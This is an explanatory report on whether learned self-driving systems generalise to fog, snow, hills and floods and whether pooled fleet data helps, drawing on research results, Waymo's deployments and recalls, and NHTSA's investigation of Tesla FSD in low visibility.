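# Can learned driving systems handle snow, fog and hills, and does pooling fleet data help?

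## What does it mean for a learned driver to generalise?

A learned driving controller is software whose steering, braking or planned path comes entirely or largely from a model trained on data. Engineers collect examples of driving and adjust the model until its output fits them, instead of writing rules such as "slow down when the road turns white". Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and many driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise depend on such models. A controller generalises if it also drives well in situations that its training examples did not contain. How well it generalises depends on how the new situation differs from those examples, and fog is a different kind of change from a foreign city.

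### From sensors to steering

The input comes from cameras and, in many cars, from radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). In the simplest case, as in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), the model takes one colour image from a front camera and returns a steering angle and a throttle setting. Many newer models return a path instead. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at the chip maker NVIDIA. It takes images from three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "turn", with the distance and angle of the turn. It returns 15 points on the road that mark where the car should be over the next three seconds. In their simulator, a separate, rule-based controller converts those points into control commands. One practical advantage of a path over raw pedal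 and steering commands is that other software can check it for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it.

Driving systems differ in how many of their steps they train together. In a modular design, separate components detect objects, predict where they will move, and plan the car's path. Engineers can trace a failure to one component, but information gets lost between components, and a detector that scores well on detection may still give the planner poor input. An end-to-end design trains all the steps together towards the final driving output. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that many end-to-end systems still keep internal structure, such as a top-down map of the scene, and count as end-to-end because training shapes that structure for planning.

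Companies still disagree about whether a single end-to-end model should do all the driving. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end design, and the developer Wayve trains one model for the whole task, which it says adapts more easily to new cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, combines a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data with a slower vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the system also keeps explicit representations of objects and road layout, which allow safety checks while the car drives. A Waymo vice president told Axios that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's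 no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues credit end-to-end systems with better generalisation but expect them to need extensive retraining for a new setting, which is nearly the opposite of Wayve's claim about adaptation. Wayve and Waymo are both defending their own products, and only measurements in unfamiliar places can settle which design adapts better.

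### Learning by imitation

Most of these models learn mainly by imitation learning, which means training a controller to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network, trained on simulated road images, that steered a van along a 400-metre path through woods in sunny autumn weather at half a metre per second. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how NVIDIA applied the idea on public roads, using a larger network trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving.

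Each training example for the NVIDIA network pairs a camera image with the human driver's steering at that moment, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Suppose the driver is rounding a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so the target is 0.020. The network returns 0.012, which would suit a gentler bend of about 83 metres. The error is 0.008, and its square is 0.000064. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how each of the network's roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, affected that result, and training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. This step is repeated over many images. The procedure has no explicit rules about lanes, kerbs or snow, so the network learns to respond to such features only so far as they help to predict the steering.

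Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so a system trained to imitate them has few examples of what to do at the edge. A small steering error carries the car towards the edge, where the camera image is unfamiliar, so the next steering command is worse and the errors compound. The NVIDIA engineers therefore added side-camera images and artificially shifted views to the training data, each with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

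### What the training data cover

The training distribution is the mix of situations from which the training data were drawn, including how often each occurs. Naumann and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. Their largest set holds 8,192 hours of driving, about 70 per cent of it on dry roads, 25 per cent on wet roads and 5 per cent on snow or ice. About 84 per cent of the data come from daytime and 9 per cent from night, and only 4 per cent come from rural roads.

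Snow and ice make up five per cent of the set's 8,192 hours, or about 410 hours, but particular combinations of conditions are much rarer. If road type, time of day and road surface varied independently, the set would contain about an hour and a half of driving on snowy rural roads at night. Heavy snow, dense fog and flooded roads are rare conditions because each makes up a small share of driving and comes in versions that are rarer still.

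Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the situations met in use. The generalisation gap is the resulting drop in performance from familiar test conditions to shifted ones. A test can include one shift and leave out another. Naumann and colleagues tested in different regions from those used for training, but kept the same mix of weather, light and road types. Their results therefore measure generalisation to new places under familiar conditions.

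Even a modest change in conditions can make a learned driver perform worse. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe how engineers tuned the successor of the 2016 network for a demonstration in Las Vegas, using data recorded on the course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. Quick retraining with the new light and objects fixed both problems.

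### Three kinds of shift

A new condition can make a controller fail in different ways, which some notation helps to distinguish. Let x be the controller's input, a an action, s the state of the car and its surroundings, and s' the state a moment later. P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(a|x) is the probability that a competent driver takes action a when the input is x. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that state s' follows when the car takes action a in state s.

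An input shift changes P(x) while the right response to each input stays the same. The standard example, also used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. An action shift changes P(a|x), so the right action for the same input is different. A response shift changes P(s'|s,a), so the same action has a different effect. Hodge and colleagues give a change in tyre friction as an example. The friction coefficient, the ratio of the largest available tyre grip to the load on the tyre, is high on dry asphalt and low on snow and ice.

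| Condition | Inputs | Right action for the same input | Response to an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls and distant objects disappear | Little change, provided the fog shows in the input | No change |
| Snow | White surfaces, hidden lane lines, snow on the sensors | A road that looks merely wet may be icy and need a lower speed | Longer braking distances, wider turns |
| Hills | The horizon moves and crests hide the road | More or less throttle; nearly the same path | Gravity slows or speeds up the car |
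| A new country's traffic rules | Different signs and markings | A different legal move at the same junction | The car responds as before; other road users may not |

Snow belongs in all three columns. It alters both the images and the grip. Black ice best illustrates the middle column, because two nearly identical images can call for quite different speeds. Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines described it in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* as nearly invisible even to advanced sensors. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) covers all three columns, describing a system that tells snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, adapts its driving to them, and adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction.

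The effect of hills depends largely on what the controller outputs. A controller that sets the throttle directly needs a different setting on a slope, while the path planned by a path-planning controller barely changes, because separate software follows the path and adjusts for gravity. Hills can also distort the training data. NVIDIA's 2016 work generated artificially shifted views by assuming that the ground below the horizon was flat, an approximation its designers considered fine for flat terrain.

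A new country's rules are the clearest case of an action shift. At a red light, a driver turning right may go after stopping in most of the United States but must usually wait in Europe. Ullrich and colleagues also list differences in customs, including pedestrian priority, honking and the tolerance of traffic violations. Recordings from both places then contain the same picture with opposite actions. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two, a partial right turn that is useful in neither place. The conflict goes away if the input also includes the country.

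That remedy shows that the three kinds of shift depend partly on what the engineers choose to measure. Adding a road-temperature sensor moves some of the difference between wet asphalt and ice from the action column to the input column. The scheme is still worth keeping, because success against one kind of shift is poor evidence of success against another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning methods in small grid worlds and in published benchmarks, and found that the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed. Grid worlds are very different from roads, but the same reasoning applies to driving, because a controller that copes with snowy images may still be unable to stop on snow.

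### Tests and declared limits

An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recorded drive, which the model's actions cannot change. A common score is the average distance between the planned points and the human driver's path. Such tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues find them weak as final evidence. They penalise a safe path that differs from the recorded one, and a model can score well by relying on the car's own speed and heading while making little use of the cameras. They also never put the car in the positions its own errors would lead to.

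In a closed-loop test, the model's actions determine its next input. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator ran this kind of test on recorded video. The network returned a steering command for one frame, a mathematical model of the vehicle calculated where that command would take the car, and software warped the next frame to match the new position. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator moved it back and counted six seconds as non-autonomous. Ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 per cent autonomy.

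An open-loop test cannot directly reveal the response shift caused by snow, because the learned driver's commands never move the car. A closed-loop simulator can, but only if its vehicle model includes the loss of grip. A simulator that combined snowy images with dry-road physics would test only how the driver handles the change in inputs.

Tests also differ in how much exposure the controller has had to the new condition. Zero-shot use means driving in a new place or condition without any training data from it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted dataset, as in the hurried repair in Las Vegas. A good result after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the car would have driven before it.

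Developers limit their exposure to unfamiliar conditions by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which they consider the system fit. The declared domain may not match what the model can actually do. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, so the developers make no claim about them. But the detector may fail on a rare European sign, even though it is inside the domain, because the training data had too few examples. Snow can likewise be inside the declared domain but rare in the training data.

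### What a fleet might add

Fleet pooling means centrally collecting data from many vehicles to train or update a shared model or map. Developers hope it will help in two ways.

One argument for pooling data is that a fleet will collect enough examples of rare conditions. If snow and ice make up 5 per cent of driving, a car on the road for an hour a day records about 18 hours of them in a year. Ten thousand such cars record more than 180,000 hours, though many of those hours will show the same few storms. Pooling could also help cars learn about conditions that their own city hasn't had. Waymo took its cars to Denver partly for the winter weather, but the city had its warmest winter in decades. Its spokesperson told Westword that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", and mentioned routine snowstorms in Minneapolis as one source of that learning. Waymo also describes a quicker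 kind of sharing, in which each car sends data on conditions to the rest of the fleet in the same city. That can warn the next car about an icy street without retraining.

The other hope is for local specialisation, which means better performance in one region or condition, gained by adapting a shared system to it. A car in a steep, snowy city would then drive as a good local driver does. This conflicts somewhat with the first hope, since one model trained on everybody's roads may learn behaviour that suits the average road. Waymo says it is building a single system for both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. Ullrich and colleagues consider full generalisation across all environments and vehicles neither likely nor appropriate, because some differences call for different behaviour. They also consider a separate model for every place too inefficient, so they propose starting from shared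 skills and fine-tuning them first for the country and then for the vehicle.

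## How do today's systems fare in snow, fog and floods on real roads?

By October 2025 Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in warm places such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In the winter plans it published that month, Waymo put its experience of snow at "tens of thousands of miles". That is equivalent to less than 0.1% of the driverless total, and the company did not say how many of the snow miles had a person at the wheel.

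Robotaxi companies usually enter a city in stages. In supervised testing, the software drives while a trained specialist sits at the wheel, ready to take over. In driverless testing, the driver's seat is empty and any passengers are usually employees. The company then opens the service to the public. A video of a robotaxi crossing a snowy junction is much weaker evidence of the software's ability at the first stage than at the last, because the specialist may have corrected the car a minute earlier, off camera.

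Waymo has had more practice with fog because it carries the public in San Francisco. It said in 2025 that its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it gave no crash rates for any of these conditions.

### Waymo's preparation for winter

Waymo's winter programme has four steps. First, engineers sort winter weather into types, because a light dusting, a whiteout, slush, tyre tracks in snow and bare ice pose different problems. Waymo gathered examples in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Second, engineers extend the existing driving system to handle these types, and fit heaters and cleaning gear to keep the sensors clear. Third, they test the result on public roads, on closed courses where the car can safely lose its grip on ice, and in simulation, where they can rehearse events such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans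 in early 2025. Fourth, Waymo expands its service, with guidelines for when the cars will operate in local conditions.

Under that last step, a city could have a robotaxi service that stops when it snows. Waymo published no pass marks or results for the programme, so outsiders cannot tell how much snow a car must handle before the company lets it carry passengers.

In March 2026 Waymo released footage of its cars on slushy streets in six cities. In the Philadelphia clip, a car drives along a freshly ploughed Market Street with a light dusting of snow, while conditions are tougher in the clips from New York, Denver and Detroit (Hunt, 2026). The footage is evidence that the cars can drive through snow and slush, but not of how often the cars need help, because Waymo chose the clips.

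Some of what Waymo learned that winter had little to do with steering or braking. It told Hunt that it was studying "how each city responds to snow", including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport. Snowbanks also complicate pickups. The cars could already recognise a snowbank and drive around it, but might still stop where a passenger would have to climb over one. Riders could then tap a button to make the car pull ahead. This kind of knowledge is partly local, so a system that can handle slush in Detroit may still lack information about which streets Philadelphia ploughs first.

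Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reported that Denver's mild winter did not delay Waymo's launch there, although its test cars still had people in the driver's seat. The city therefore became an unplanned trial of fleet pooling, since Waymo's cars would face heavy local snow with skills learned largely elsewhere.

The testing continued into spring. KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026) covers a Waymo car photographed on 12 April in the snowy centre of Truckee, in the Sierra Nevada, where the company was testing its newest system with a safety driver. A computer scientist told KUNR that California lets Waymo test with a safety driver anywhere in the state, but without one only in certain areas near the big coastal cities. The driver's presence in Truckee is therefore weak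 evidence about the software, because the permit would have required one anyway.

The newest system is Waymo's sixth generation of sensors and software, which began driving without specialists on board in 2026. Waymo says it designed the system partly for places with extreme winter weather, and that new radar algorithms improve performance in rain and snow. It also says the design draws on nearly 200 million driverless miles. Earlier hardware drove those miles in big cities with mostly mild winters, so they are better evidence of how the system handles traffic than ice.

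### Has Waymo carried the public in snow?

Waymo gave its first public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). In November, city officials counted 60 vehicles working across 50 square miles (Denver7, *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*). By 4 December, the fleet had passed 100 vehicles (KUNC, 2026, *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*).

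Waymo's early record in Denver is good on crashes but weaker on unexpected situations. A police lieutenant told councillors that Waymo cars had been in four collisions since they began driving in the city. All were minor, nobody was hurt, and Waymo was not at fault in any; in three, another driver hit the Waymo and left. But one car drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market as vendors were setting up. A city official said it had treated a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road. Waymo cars also drove into active paving work, including wet asphalt. None of these reports involves snow. Under Colorado law, Denver cannot require Waymo to share data, including data on how the cars perform in their first storms.

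Testing in Detroit is at an earlier stage. WXYZ's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* reports that Waymo began fully driverless testing there in autumn 2026, after months with people at the wheel. Only Waymo employees could ride at first. A Detroit official told WXYZ that the city had shared lessons with Waymo from the city's own "successful cold-weather" pilot of autonomous vehicles, but the official gave no mileage or results.

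Waymo's hardest winter tests are in Fairbanks, Alaska, and they are supervised. Governor Mike Dunleavy welcomed the company on 5 November 2026 with a post about ice, snow and long periods of darkness. Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026) says the company plans to run closed-course tests and collect heavy-snow data. Local officials had little warning, Herbert (2026) reported in *But can it swing through a coffee hut?*, and by mid-November a resident had spotted test cars near the airport. A Waymo spokesman promised a specialist at the wheel, according to RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026). The head of the city's transport planning body said the cars would face ice fog, ridges of ploughed snow, and road markings that are hard to see through the ice.

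| Place | Latest stage reported | Snow driving reported |
|---|---|---|
| Truckee, California | Supervised testing, April 2026 | Yes, with a safety driver |
| Philadelphia | Supervised testing, winter 2025–26 | Yes, light snow with a driver aboard |
| Fairbanks | Supervised testing, November 2026 | Heavy-snow tests with a specialist; no results yet |
| Detroit | Driverless testing, autumn 2026 | Only from the previous winter, with a person at the wheel |
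| Denver | Public driverless service since September 2026 | Only from the previous winter, with a person at the wheel |

In every reported case of a Waymo driving in snow, someone could have taken over. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported on 23 November 2026 that the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions, nearly three months after the Denver launch. Up to early December, there was no published evidence that Waymo had carried the public through snow without a driver. A passenger in Denver may have had such a ride without any reporter noticing, and a single storm could change this finding. The Fairbanks programme also suggests that Waymo thinks it still has work to do on heavy snow.

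### Slowing down, then driving in

Floods have tested Waymo's driverless service much more severely than snow. Waymo launched in San Antonio in late February 2026 and had a few dozen cars there. On 20 April, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The water swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

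Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles running the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It said that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

The sensors and software had detected the hazard, but the car still took the wrong action. Waymo gave no cause in the public report, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the decision to continue came from a learned model or a hand-written rule. One plausible explanation is that most wet patches are shallow, and drivers rightly slow down and carry on through them. It is often hard to judge the water's depth from its surface, so a dangerous flood can look much like a harmless puddle but call for the opposite action. Black ice poses a similar problem.

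As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This did not give the cars the ability to judge water. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the agency required Waymo to describe it later in an amended report.

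Restrictions of this sort depend on knowing in advance where the water will be. On 20 May storms crossed Atlanta, and another unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes a passenger's account of a taxi that got stuck while trying to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo told the newspaper that its flood precautions were already in place, but that the streets had flooded before any flash-flood advisory went out. It added that weather-service alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer when asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. The next day it announced that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already closed.

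Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists two changes, alerts that react faster to heavy rain and software that is better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the car's route. The second change is meant to improve the driving itself. Waymo opened the service to all riders in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published a measure of how well the new software distinguishes a puddle from a flood.

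Waymo's updated fleet struggled in San Francisco on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. One robotaxi blocked a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park, and another sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A third idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., after the cars began to stall.

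The danger in San Antonio was a car that kept going, whereas most of the trouble in San Francisco came from cars that had stopped. Stopping is clearly the better mistake, but a stationary car in a flooded junction can delay an ambulance, and a competent local driver would have turned round or taken a higher street. It is unclear whether the new software explains the difference, because the press accounts don't establish why each car stopped. Some may have driven into water and broken down.

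When the next storm was forecast, Waymo talked with the city for several days and then shut down its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the weather arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. This is hard to fault as a safety policy, but it means that seven months after the San Antonio accident, Waymo was responding to severe rain by suspending service, even in a city where it has operated for years.

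Such pauses affect how to read Waymo's safety figures. The company says it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. That figure is an average over the weather in which Waymo chose to operate, whereas human drivers' records include storms.

Even a very high crash rate in a rare condition may barely change the average. Suppose one mile in a thousand is snowy and the crash rate on snow is 20 times the rate on clear roads. The overall rate would then be 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 1.019 times the rate on clear roads, a rise of 1.9 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. To reveal the problem, Waymo would have to publish crashes and miles separately for each kind of weather.

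### Tesla's low-visibility crashes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, runs in privately owned cars, and the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. The system relies on cameras alone, so when fog or low sun blinds them, safety depends on the driver knowing in time. Tesla therefore added software that is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

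NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed that stage on 18 March 2026, when the count had reached nine crashes. A second NHTSA document with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is a more advanced stage of investigation, but it is not a finding that the cars have a defect. NHTSA's table lists one death and one injury, though press counts vary. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

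In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect that ordinary conditions such as glare and airborne dust were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Either way, the driver had little or no time to react. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

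Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. Investigators believe that some crashes went unreported as a result, which would put the total above nine.

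Tesla is much more confident in public. In April 2025 it told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Both claims appear in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026). The agency asked for the tests behind the first claim and whether the second matches what the system has done in testing or on the road.

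Another post on NHTSA's list makes a bold case for pooling fleet data. Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its global fleet covers that distance every three and a half minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day. Tesla concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This doesn't follow, because a fleet can meet a rare condition many times without its developer picking out those recordings, labelling them correctly and training on them. Nine crashes in so much driving are too few to establish how safe FSD is. But low sun and dust are ordinary conditions, and in these cases FSD still lacked a reliable warning about them, despite having the largest fleet of its kind.

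Some of NHTSA's questions could show where the process failed. The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the datasets used for two versions of the warning software. It also asked how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog and smoke, compared with clear conditions. Finally, it requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using only cameras.

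NHTSA also asked Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It asked about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs those changes involved. Drivers learn to ignore a system that gives too many false warnings, but one tuned to warn less often may warn too late about dangerous fog or miss it.

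Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on the individual crashes and on the design of the alerts. The answer about training examples was still due in August. The public may not see the answers, since Tesla had already asked the agency to withhold parts of an earlier reply about eight crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the probe as still under way.

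NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even complete and public answers might not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog.

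## Why do fog, snow and hills cause trouble?

Learned driving systems struggle in bad conditions partly because they have too few training examples, which a large fleet could in principle supply. The other causes are physical. Fog scatters light before it reaches the camera, snow reduces the grip that brakes depend on, and the brow of a hill blocks the view of the road beyond it. With more data, a controller can learn to respond better to all three, but it can't recover information that never reached the camera.

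### How fog hides a car

Fog droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a distant car to the camera. They also scatter daylight toward the camera, which washes out the image. The standard model of both effects, Koschmieder's law, gives the recorded brightness of an object at distance d as I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd). J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and β measures how thick the fog is. The contrast between a car and the road beside it therefore falls with distance as exp(−βd).

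Visibility, V, is the distance at which contrast drops to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 2 per cent, V = 3.912/β, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. When V is 50 metres, β is about 0.078 per metre, and a car 40 metres away keeps about 4 per cent of its contrast. If the car would be 100 levels darker than the road in clear air, on the usual 256-level brightness scale, it is only about 4 levels darker in this fog, and camera noise can hide that difference.

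Researchers don't all use the same threshold. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses 5 per cent, which makes V about 3.0/β. In 50-metre fog defined this way, the same car would keep about 9 per cent of its contrast, so two studies of "50-metre fog" may have tested quite different fogs.

Fog weakens lidar signals more because the light must cross the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2βd). In the 2 per cent example, about 0.2 per cent of the pulse survives the trip to the car and back, before counting the usual losses from distance and reflection. Droplets near the sensor also send light straight back (backscatter). If their echo is stronger than the car's, the lidar reports a false obstacle in mid-air near the sensor and misses the car.

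In dense simulated fog, Panwar and colleagues' lidar returned almost nothing beyond about 36 metres. Real fog can be worse; *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) put the limit at 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. It might help to record the full shape of each returning pulse and look for a car's faint echo behind the fog's. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides a dataset for this, but it doesn't yet include natural fog or detection results.

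Fog affects radar much less. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through with very little scattering. But radar captures only coarse detail. The radar that Bijelic and colleagues used could separate directions about 1 degree apart, or 1.2 metres at a distance of 70 metres, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car may merge with it into one echo.

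### What each sensor loses

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe in the winter months of 2019 to record real fog and snow. They trained car detectors only on the clear-weather recordings, then tested them on recordings from other places and in other weather. The scores below are average precision out of 100, which combines the share of real cars found with the share of detections that are correct.

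| Sensor input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, combined at the last step | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, weighted by local information | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Dense fog cut the lidar score by more than half and left the camera score almost unchanged. The camera result is surprising given the physics, but the test scenes may explain some of it. Traffic thins out in bad weather, so fewer cars block one another from view and they are easier to detect. The radar score even rose, which Bijelic and colleagues attribute to simpler scenes.

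The last two rows show that performance depends heavily on how a system combines its sensors. Combining them at the last step did worse in dense fog than using the camera alone, because the detector had learned from clear-weather data to rely on lidar and camera agreeing. The better design calculates how much variety each small patch of sensor data contains. A patch of uniform grey has little, so the network can give it less weight. The engineers also switched sensors off at random during training, so the network had to learn to work without any one of them.

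Panwar and colleagues used a driving simulator to record each of 666 scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog, with the same vehicles in the same places. A camera detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 out of 1 in clear air and 0.272 in dense fog. A detector of the same design trained on dense-fog images scored 0.647 in dense fog, recovering nearly nine-tenths of the loss. The foggy images still contained faint traces of most vehicles, but the clear-weather detector hadn't learned to use them. Software that removed the haze before detection helped less, with a best score of 0.438.

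Distribution shift caused much of the damage for cameras. For lidar, extra data did little in the densest fog. A lidar detector trained on a mixture of fogs scored 0.783 there, and one trained on two and a half times as many scenes scored 0.758. The difference may be chance, but it fits Panwar and colleagues' explanation that too few laser points remain for a detector to use. When they combined camera and lidar, training on dense fog alone scored 0.776, while training on the large mixture scored 0.724. This may be a small example of negative transfer, where data from other conditions make performance worse in the condition that matters.

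The simulated fog follows Koschmieder's law exactly, so cameras may recover less in real fog. The K-Radar dataset, a collection of real drives with camera, lidar and radar, includes much worse conditions. *RAF* (2026) sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by how much the camera could record. In nine of them, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no objects are visible, so no amount of training would let a system find a car from the camera alone. In another 28, it covers part of the image.

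Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, compare car detectors on K-Radar. The table gives average precision for one strong model of each kind.

| Sensor input | Normal | Fog | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 84.5 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 44.9 |
| Camera and radar | 55.7 | 63.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Radar | 60.7 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 67.6 |

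Lidar is best in normal weather, but radar is clearly better in fog and heavy snow. Radar also does better in fog than in normal weather, but that doesn't mean fog improves radar. The labelled cars were at different distances in different weather, so it is safer to compare different models in the same weather than one model across different weather. The researchers were also testing their own radar model, and Infineon, which sells radar chips, helped fund the work.

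The table covers only cars. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained their radar model on other road users as well, it scored 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. They attribute these low scores to weak echoes, interference from larger objects and a lack of examples. A fleet could supply the examples, but a pedestrian would still reflect much less of the radar signal than a car.

Many of these tests also make the detectors look better than they are. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), the usual K-Radar evaluations use the same types of weather in training and testing. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (Hamilton and Heckman, 2026) tested models that had no fog or light snow in their training data. The models had to list the nearby road users and their positions. The camera version's F1 score, which penalises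 both missed objects and false detections, was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar versions stayed above 0.44. More than 90 per cent of the object types that the camera version listed weren't there. But the radar models had an extra training stage, and each kind of weather came from a single drive, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

Camera results in fog range from almost no loss to almost total failure. The tests differed in fog density, the number of distant objects and the training data, and any of these can change the result. A claim that cameras do or don't work in fog therefore means little unless it states these conditions.

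None of these detectors drove a car, but *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop driving test in simulated fog. A controller using only a camera completed 52.4 per cent of its drives. When a thermal image was blended into the camera image, the same controller completed 86.5 per cent according to one table in the paper and 96.5 per cent according to another. The simulator produced the thermal image from its own object labels, so the image was probably cleaner than one from a real thermal camera. The test is therefore better evidence that poor visibility makes a controller fail than that thermal cameras would prevent those failures.

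### Snow covers the cues

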